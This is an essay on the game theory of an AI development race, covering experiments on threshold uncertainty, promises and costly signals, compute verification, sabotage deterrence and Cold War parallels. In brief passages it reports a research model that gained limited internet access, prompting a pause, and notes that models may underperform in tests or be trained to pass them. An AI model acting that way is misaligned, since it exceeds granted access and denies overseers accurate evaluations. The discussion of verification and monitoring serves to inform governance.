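These results suggest that in the running example, a public estimate of the danger would make restraint somewhat more likely, a milder effect than the theory implies. Together with the loudspeaker result, they also suggest that a side should worry more about whether its rival has noticed the danger at all than about whether the two sides' estimates match exactly. This comparison is tentative because the two experiments used different games and payoffs.

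### A shared loss with a known or unknown threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups that could avert a catastrophe only by acting together. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

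Before giving anything, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips. One student's payoffs in the basic version are as follows.

| Payoff to one student | Others give 15 chips each | Others give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives 15 chips** | €32.50 | €10.75 |
| **Gives nothing** | €22.75 | €16.00 |

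This is another coordination game. If the others do their share, a student who drops out saves €6 on chips but causes the €15 loss for herself and everyone else. If nobody else gives anything, she cannot prevent the loss, so she does better to keep her money.

In the other three versions, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss, the number of chips required, or both, after the students had contributed. The students knew the range of possible values, all of which were equally likely. Ten groups played each version.

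| What the students knew | Groups that averted the loss | Average chips per group | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 chips needed, loss of €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| 100–200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
| 100–200 chips needed, loss of €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

The two failures in the first row each happened because one student gave far less than they had pledged. In the last two rows, four groups gave just enough to have some chance of avoiding catastrophe, between 7 and 20 percent, but all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

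Uncertainty about the loss made no difference because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was large enough. With the others giving 15 chips each, a student gains by dropping out only if the loss is below €5.25. Similarly, in the running example, if both sides thought c was between 20 and 60, they would have the same reason to hold back as if they knew it was 40, because even 20 is more than the first-mover gain of 16. This holds when both sides have the same range in mind.

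Uncertainty about the threshold weakens the incentive to buy chips. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last one saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Including the usual €0.05 return, she would spend €1 to gain €0.20. The ten members together would gain €2, so the group would like her to buy it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody buys the expensive chips, the group cannot get past 100, and the cheap ones do nothing to prevent the catastrophe either.

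Students gave more than the zero chips that self-interest would predict, and many bought exactly the ten cheap ones. Groups that knew the threshold used their pledges to coordinate on 150 chips. Groups that did not know it pledged more on average, about 158 chips per group, but then gave about half that.

### How narrow must the uncertainty be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. In their model, X is the loss to each player, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between Q_min and Q_max. An expensive chip costs its buyer c_B and returns b. If everyone else does their share of Q_max, a player will do the same only if

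X ≥ (c_B − b)(Q_max − Q_min).

With a loss of €15 and a net cost of €0.95 per chip, a chip reduces its buyer's expected loss by less than it costs if the range is more than 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges with the same midpoint, using 100 students for each.

| Threshold | Fall in expected loss from one more chip | Groups certain to avert the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
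|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the decisive chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups. In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the third, no group avoided it, although the range was only a fifth as wide as in the last row. Better science about a threshold may therefore do little for cooperation until it can locate the threshold very precisely.

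Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold and that uncertainty about it generally did harm. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups that face none.

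### What if nobody agrees where the danger begins?

The running example has a known threshold, because both sides suffer the full loss from catastrophe as soon as either one races. Real developers do not know how capable a system must be, or how much safety work they must skip, before they lose control of it. If they expect danger to rise gradually with speed, each developer bears the full loss from slowing down a little but gets only part of the benefit. Gan's three companies faced this situation and slowed down too little.

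According to the formula, if the loss were €95 instead of €15, full cooperation would be an equilibrium again even with the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. By the same reasoning, if a step of restraint lowers a side's payoff by 1 and the catastrophe would lower it by 1,000, the step is worth taking even if it reduces the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore less damaging for sides that fear extinction and think a slower pace would help, though Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses on that scale.

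The number of players also matters. If ten players each gain equally from one player's step of restraint, they face a dilemma whenever each player's gain is between a tenth of the step's cost and the full cost. With two players, the gain must be between half the cost and the full cost, so two rival states are less likely to face this dilemma than ten companies.

Governments could agree on a threshold themselves, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. But crossing it would not set off a catastrophe the way falling short of 150 chips did, so fear of catastrophe would not enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set the threshold because one chosen by politicians would not be credible. Where there is no clear natural threshold, they recommend penalties such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that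 protects the ozone layer.

### AI races with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play rival companies in an AI race, in pairs, and 340 people completed it. In each round, choosing Safe moved a company forward one step and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then lose everything it had earned. The probability of that loss rose with the company's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

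From the second round onward, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both higher levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels, and found no difference. They had also expected participants' general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it did not.

The rival's last move predicted much more. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the round before, falling behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

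The experiment does not test whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone, because the risk was private. It does suggest that people who can see each other's moves tend to match them. That could help a side that stops first and hopes its rival will follow, but it could also lead one side to speed up when the other does.

### AI races with language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, an older and smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham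 and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game with a shared catastrophe. Six players start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group gives less than the target of 120 units in total, there is a probability p that all the players lose whatever they have left. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, and an equilibrium that reaches the target exists only if p is at least 50 percent. In an earlier experiment with these rules, half of the human groups reached the target when p was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

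Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested gave about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also gave at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. Several could correctly identify the strategy with the higher payoff at a given risk, but this hardly affected how they played. When the experimenters told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most gave far less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then responded strongly to the level of risk, giving about 8 units at 10 percent and 20 at 90 percent.

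A model that gives its fair share may therefore be following a habit rather than responding to the catastrophe. Groups that mix different models can also miss the target more often. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round, reached it in only 11 of 30 games. These results matter for anyone who lets such models negotiate or make decisions for them, but they are poor evidence about how a government would behave.

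### From students to states

Each condition had only ten groups, so the success rates are uncertain. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 44 and 97 percent. But Barrett and Dannenberg's groups succeeded 18 times out of 20 when they knew the threshold and never when they did not, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The stakes are harder to compare. The students risked €15 that the experimenters had given them, and none could lose their own money, so their choices are weak evidence of how anyone would weigh human extinction. In the models, however, restraint depends on how large the loss is relative to the gain from racing, not on the size of either. Experimenters can set that ratio and test whether behaviour changes as predicted, but they cannot find out what ratio a government or company believes it faces.

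Governments may also reason differently from students because they employ analysts to study what a rival knows. They might be less reassured by partly shared knowledge than the butchers and bakers were. The people in the experiments were strangers, and the Magdeburg students were identified to each other only by letters and played for real only once. States and AI companies know their rivals, expect to deal with them again and can retaliate, which could make their promises more believable. They may also have old grievances and secrets to protect. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters most.

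The largest difference is what the players knew at the start. In Magdeburg, every student received the same instructions, answered control questions about them, and had good reason to think that everyone else believed them too. The loss was the same for everyone and as close to common knowledge as an experimenter could make it. The 18 successes show what people can do under those conditions, but rivals in an AI race have no experimenter whose account of the danger they all accept.

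## How could rivals make the danger common knowledge?

Rival governments and companies have no experimenter to tell them the stakes, so they would have to agree on what the danger is themselves. For restraint, each side has to think that racing is dangerous, believe that its rival thinks so too, believe that the rival knows this, and expect the rival to act on it. The methods below change different beliefs, and each method can fail.

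### Public declarations

Suppose A and B have each learned from spies that the other is alarmed, but A thinks B still doubts that A is alarmed, and B likewise thinks A doubts that B is. In the running example, both then race, and more secret reports would not help much. Now suppose the two leaders stand on the same stage and declare that a race could destroy both countries. Each sees the other listening, so if both are sincere and expect to be believed, this removes the doubt that caused the race, even though neither learns anything new about AI or the other's opinion of the danger.

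Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, conclude that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. A side that does not know what its rival has misread cannot correct the mistake.

Before the 2024 elections, the campaign group ControlAI asked politicians to commit publicly to treating superintelligence as a threat of catastrophe and extinction. It wanted heads of state to say so in speeches, candidates in their manifestos, and governments jointly through bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the UN. It called these commitments a first step towards global common knowledge of the risk. The joint statements would probably contribute more to it than the manifestos, which a foreign government may dismiss as meant for voters.

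Common knowledge can coordinate people without much enforcement. Most drivers stop at a red light even when nobody would fine them, because they know the drivers on the other road have a green light and expect them to stop. But a driver who stops needlessly loses only a few seconds, while a side that holds back alone in the running example gets 4, its worst result.

Fatalism can also keep rivals racing after they declare the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Someone with that belief will race even if everyone's fear is common knowledge. To change his mind, the others would have to declare what they will do, and he would have to believe them.

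### Why a promise may prove nothing

Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such promises can be worthless even in a coordination game. Suppose A is alarmed but plans to race because it distrusts B. A gets 36 if B restrains and 20 if B races, so it will promise restraint to encourage B to restrain. A would make the same promise if it meant to keep it, so B can't tell from the promise what A will do. An unalarmed side that plans to race also has reason to promise restraint, because it gets 66 instead of 50 if its rival restrains. In the RAND model, a side that races gains g (here 16) from its rival's restraint, however great the danger is.

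The objection depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so he has nothing to gain by lying.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied that it matters whether a side decides before or after it speaks. If A has already decided to race, Aumann is right. But if A speaks before deciding and expects B to believe it, A then does best by keeping its word, because it gets 60 instead of 36.

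Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both arguments on 252 people in Barcelona, using stag hunts in which even a player who defected wanted the other to cooperate. Before the players chose, one in each pair could send a written note saying what they intended to do. Senders promised to cooperate 95 percent of the time, and both players cooperated in 86 percent of cases. Without notes, both cooperated in only 13 to 21 percent. When senders chose before writing the note, the results were erratic and closer to what Aumann expected. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of them did.

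Promises were less effective in another experiment, in which both players sent messages. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) found that agreements are fragile when each player prefers the other to cooperate regardless of their own choice. Charness reports from an earlier version of this work that, after both players had promised to cooperate, they did so 50 percent of the time in a game like Aumann's, compared with 96 percent in a game where a defector gained nothing from the other's cooperation.

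These players knew which game they were in, and they kept their promises in the stag hunt but broke them in the prisoner's dilemma. In an AI race, A may not know which of the two games B sees. A promise can therefore help when each side already thinks the other is probably alarmed, but it does little when committed racers are common, as Baliga and Sjöström's model of talk also implies.

### Concessions that only an alarmed side would make

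If words are not enough, a side can make a concession. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that this can reassure a rival if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The concession has to be small enough for a trustworthy side to risk, but large enough that an exploiter would not make it just to appear trustworthy.

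The running example has this property. The table measures each payoff from what the side would get if both raced.

| Gain compared with mutual racing | Alarmed side (c = 40) | Unalarmed side (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 40 | 10 |
| It races, rival restrains | 16 | 16 |
| It restrains, rival races | −16 | −16 |

Both kinds of side lose 16 if a rival exploits them, but the alarmed side gains much more from mutual restraint.

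Suppose each side thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other is alarmed, far below the 40 percent that restraint requires. Before the main choice, they face a smaller one of the same kind, such as whether to suspend one line of research for a few months. If both restrain, each concludes that the other is alarmed, so an alarmed side restrains in the main choice too. Otherwise, both race in the main choice.

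If the first step has a fifth of the stakes of the main choice, an alarmed side that restrains has a 10 percent chance of gaining 8 now and 40 later, and a 90 percent chance of losing 3.2, so it gains 1.9 on average. An unalarmed side that pretends to be alarmed and then exploits its rival has a 10 percent chance of gaining 2 now and 16 later, and the same 90 percent chance of losing 3.2, so it loses 1.1 on average. The next table gives the expected gains for this step and for a smaller and a larger one.

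| Stakes of the first step, compared with the main choice | Alarmed side restrains / races | Unalarmed side restrains / races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | too cheap: an unalarmed side would fake it |
| 20% | 1.9 / 0.3 | −1.1 / 0.3 | only an alarmed side restrains |
| 50% | −1.2 / 0.8 | −5.1 / 0.8 | too expensive: nobody restrains |

The signal works for any first step between about 11 and 33 percent of the main stakes. If each side saw only a 1 percent chance that the other was alarmed, the step would have to be between about 1 and 2.6 percent. Kydd found that a suitable step exists however little the players trust each other, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to race at both stages. If two alarmed sides both make the concession, they also settle their doubts about what the other knows, because each side sees both concessions.

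People respond to such signals less strongly than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had 321 people play a two-stage game based on Kydd's. As predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second stage when the first stage had moderate stakes. Kydd's theory also implies that low initial trust should not be an obstacle, but when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even with moderate stakes.

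Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the UN that he would cut his armed forces by half a million soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that still hoped to threaten Western Europe would have given up a lot by doing this.

AI developers may struggle to find a concession of the right size. A company that suspends a nearly finished training run gives up almost nothing, while one that stops work on its main model for a year may lose its place in the race. A rival can tell the two apart only if it knows how far the run had got and what else the company is working on, and companies keep both secret.

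### Evidence that both sides can see

A signal of alarm does not persuade a side that sees little danger. That side needs evidence, and it may distrust a rival's study if its slowing down would benefit the rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists agreements to share knowledge of AI risks among those states could already verify, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. The recipient still has to judge whether the knowledge is authentic and complete.

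In a joint test, each side can check the method, see the result and know that the other has seen it too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, without revealing the data. Rival states could run one side's secret tests on the other's secret model in the same way.

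Rivals could still disagree about what a test result meant. A test can show that a model helps people make a pathogen, but not how likely its successor is to escape control. A model might also perform below its real ability, which Harack and colleagues list as an open challenge in testing.

The two sides could instead agree on a limit without agreeing on the danger. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that a run of a given size produces more capable models as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that verifiers would look for large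 training runs because people understand the dangers too poorly to ban dangerous AI directly. As with the limits Barrett and Dannenberg discuss, crossing such a line would not itself cause a disaster, so the parties would need other reasons to respect it.

An accident can persuade people who dispute every test result. On 28 April 1986, a Swedish nuclear power plant detected fallout from the explosion at Chernobyl two days earlier. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. By then it could not have kept it secret, and everyone knew that everyone else knew about it. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents quickly.

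But the two sides may draw different lessons from an accident. Many people in the West blamed Chernobyl on Soviet reactor design rather than on nuclear power itself. If A has an AI accident, B may conclude that A is careless and that B should build the technology first. In Tan's model, that belief gives B a stronger reason to race.

### Checking what the rival does

Evidence, signals and declarations can all show A that B is alarmed, but an alarmed B will still race if it expects A to race. If A knows that B has stopped and will stay stopped, an alarmed A does best to hold back too, even if B stopped for a reason other than alarm, such as running out of chips.

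Imperfect inspections can provide enough confidence. Suppose A sees a 30 percent chance that B has stopped. An inspection always clears a side that has stopped, but misses 60 percent of secret races. A clean report raises A's confidence to about 42 percent, which is just enough when c is 40. When c is 20, A needs 80 percent confidence, so the inspection can miss at most about 11 percent of secret races.

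Verification can restrain even a side that doesn't fear catastrophe. As in the repeated version of the RAND model, that side may hold back if it expects its rival to quickly detect any racing and race in return.

Harack and colleagues think verifiers should concentrate on computing hardware, because chips are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. States can look for large data centres by using satellites or tracking electricity supplies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' records could reveal hidden sites, cameras could show whether anyone had moved or tampered with chips, and checks of building plans could rule out secret rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras and design checks at nuclear sites.

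It is harder to find out what the chips are calculating without learning the owner's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. As a data centre trains or runs a model, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that identify the data without revealing them.
2. The owner later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and continue to guard.
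3. Software there checks that the data match the commitments, and then tests whether the computation broke the rules.
4. Only the result comes out. The verifier never sees the owner's model, and the owner never sees the verifier's tests, so it cannot train a model to pass them.

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Some of the equipment might take only months to build because it would sit in the network rather than on the chips. New chip features would take years, and nobody can check an advanced chip's full structure without destroying it.

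Existing chips have a weaker form of this protection, called confidential computing. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models. It would let outside auditors examine a company's training data and internal workings, whereas today they can usually only ask the model questions. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets against a determined attack by the United States or China.

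Developers might still evade inspection by spreading a training run over many small sites. Better algorithms could also let them do more with chips that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues would therefore put every group of more than 16 leading chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility and restrict some AI research. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of their plan, because research is much harder to watch than a data centre.

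### Threats of sabotage

A side can also try to stop its rival by threatening it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage, which they called mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage the rival projects they found most dangerous, through cyberattacks at first and missiles as a last resort. The threat is meant to change what B expects A to do. An unalarmed B gains only 6 by racing against a restrained rival (66 instead of 60), so the threat would deter B if it expected sabotage to lower its payoff by more than 6 on average.

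A and B need the same understanding of what would provoke A to attack. Otherwise, B may cross the red line by accident, and A may mistake ordinary research for a violation. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this line gradually, as AI takes over more of their research, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A foreign government would also struggle to see how far they had got. The plan's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges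 it could have reached.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. States could clarify their limits through talks, and if talks failed, a small act of sabotage would serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

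This reply works better for attacks on a power grid, which everyone would notice, than for research inside a laboratory. A state that cannot see what its rival is doing has a reason to strike early. Suppose A is restraining itself and suspects that B is secretly racing. If A is right and does nothing, its payoff is 4 instead of 60. If sabotage would stop B but reduce A's payoff by 10 (a made-up figure), A should strike once it thinks the chance that B is racing is above 18 percent. At that threshold, there is still an 82 percent chance that B is innocent. B may foresee this and hide its work or strike first.

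Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could drive states to escalate early or by mistake, but they attribute the danger to superintelligence itself and think that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They may be right, but the threat of sabotage would still depend on the same information as an inspected agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

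Deterrence also requires some shared view of the stakes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will become much more aware of the stakes, but that its establishment probably will not readily accept speculation about one country gaining a decisive advantage. If China does not see why the United States would treat a research project as a threat to American survival, it may not take a US warning seriously.

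### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Cold War rivals had a joint declaration as well as shared evidence of a catastrophe. In the autumn of 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues presented calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", in which even a country that escaped retaliation might starve. Soviet scientists ran their own climate model and reached similar conclusions, and the two groups discussed their results over a public satellite link between Washington and Moscow. Later models predicted milder cooling, but by then both sides had seen scientists from the two countries agree on the basic danger.

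In November 1985, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan met in Geneva and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used almost the same words in 1982, before the research on nuclear winter appeared, so it cannot have been the source of his view. Gorbachev later said the research had been a great stimulus to act. The declaration added a public agreement between the two leaders, which each could quote back to the other.

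The declaration did not end the arms race. The Soviet stockpile kept growing and reached around 40,000 warheads in 1986. Both leaders could sincerely want to avoid a nuclear war and still think that more weapons made one less likely. In an AI race, by contrast, building the technology may itself cause the catastrophe, so a similar declaration would more clearly imply what each side should do.

The United States and the Soviet Union began to destroy weapons after they had agreed on how to check each other's compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with making such treaties possible. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons, so fear and inspections do not fully explain the cuts. But the sequence fits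 the theory, in which shared fear makes both sides want an agreement and verification lets them rely on it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Three years after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed a treaty that banned their development, production and stockpiling. In the preamble, the states called the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". But the treaty did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

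The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, the anthrax did not cross a border, and outsiders argued about the cause for more than a decade. The British and American governments learned the scale of the programme after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

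This was the kind of promise Aumann warned about, since the Soviet Union gained from American restraint whether or not it kept its own word. The treaty's language about horror did not show that Soviet leaders feared these weapons more than they valued them. American leaders had given theirs up partly because they saw little military use for them alongside nuclear weapons.

Real restraint did not reassure the other side either. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was running a secret programme of its own until he visited its former facilities in 1991. Giving up the weapons was a sacrifice, but Soviet officials could not confirm that the United States had made it.

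Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research. Governments could raise the same objections to AI inspections. These objections are probably easier to answer for large data centres than for research that a small team can do almost anywhere. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their operators may be able to prove what they computed without revealing the details.

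## What do governments and AI companies now know about each other's fears?

By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly supported a slower pace of development, and the American and Chinese presidents had talked about AI risks in person. Some kinds of evidence do more than others to establish common knowledge. A leader's public statements may differ from what the leader privately believes. If a leader also acknowledges that a rival is worried, the two sides have begun to reach the second level of common knowledge, in which each knows what the other knows. Actions are harder to fake than words, but they can be ambiguous, because a side that fears catastrophe but expects its rival to race acts just like a side that sees no danger.

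### The heads of the AI companies

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, and Roussel and colleagues point out that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did too. Each executive could see the others' names on it, which made their public position close to common knowledge, but the statement didn't commit anyone to act.

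Two of the three went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted more time, but thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. A side that would stop if everyone else did has the preferences of an alarmed side. But an unalarmed company could have said the same with little risk of having to stop, since nobody expected everyone else to.

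In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also mention an open letter whose signatories, including over 1,300 computer scientists, asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would require.

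The four men's public exchange is the closest thing in the record to common knowledge of alarm. Because they were responding to one another, each knows that the others say they are worried and that they have heard him say it too. But they still don't know what to expect from one another. An executive can support a slower pace for the whole industry while waiting for someone else to slow down first.

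### What the companies have done

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was a weak signal to rivals. In the earlier example of a concession that only an alarmed side would make, the first step had to carry between 11 and 33 percent of the stakes of the main choice. If the main choice is whether to slow down for a year, eleven days is about 3 percent. A company with no fear of extinction might also stop for eleven days to fix a security problem.

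*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 29 September the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Each company can learn from such an agreement that its rivals have accepted the same terms, but not whether they will keep to them.

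Development continued, and Anthropic released new models in November. That month, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The critics objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Steven Pinker, who worked on many of the experiments on common knowledge, signed the statement.

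The critics' complaint about the abandoned commitments is fair, but it does not show that Amodei's fear is insincere. A side that is alarmed but expects its rival to race would refuse to stop alone while asking everyone to stop together. A company that wanted to race and sound responsible would do the same, so its rivals would find it hard to tell the difference.

Trying to clear up such doubts can also bring legal trouble. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers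 assume, as game theorists do, that rivals can coordinate by stating their intentions in public. If the subscribers win, executives will have a reason to stop saying what they would do if others slowed down, which is what their rivals most need to know.

### Could a few people settle it?

Katja Grace doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), she points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and asks what exactly prevents them from agreeing to pause. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She asks whether, if they decided on a mutual pause, they would really fail to win over the other people they needed or work out how to police it. She accepts that they would need China's leader too, but asks whether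 he refuses to talk or whether they have nothing he wants.

Grace's short post consists mostly of questions, which are useful because talk of an arms race can become an excuse for not trying. Later events answered some of them. The four executives publicly supported a slower pace, and Xi Jinping was willing to discuss AI safety. In July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues proposed in an essay a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies would share everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. But Grace does not mention the American president, who by September was openly dismissing calls for a slowdown.

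Even a small group is harder to coordinate than a pair. With c at 40, a side has to be 40 percent sure that everyone else will stop. If the others decide independently, and g and c do not change with their number, the side needs much more confidence in each of them:

| Number of others who must all stop | Confidence needed in each if c = 40 | Confidence needed in each if c = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
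| 3 | 74% | 46% |
| 4 | 80% | 56% |
| 9 | 90% | 77% |

Each of Grace's four executives has to rely on three others, or four if the leader of China is included. But people who know each other and can talk do not decide independently. If all of them are likely to make the same choice, the requirement falls towards the value in the first row. This supports Grace's view that it helps to have so few people involved.

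### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

Donald Trump responded to Amodei's call the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He said some guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He was more concerned about losing the lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTechNews reported these remarks in *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He also called the safety concerns a "hoax" and said the only guardrail needed was a president with a high IQ, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

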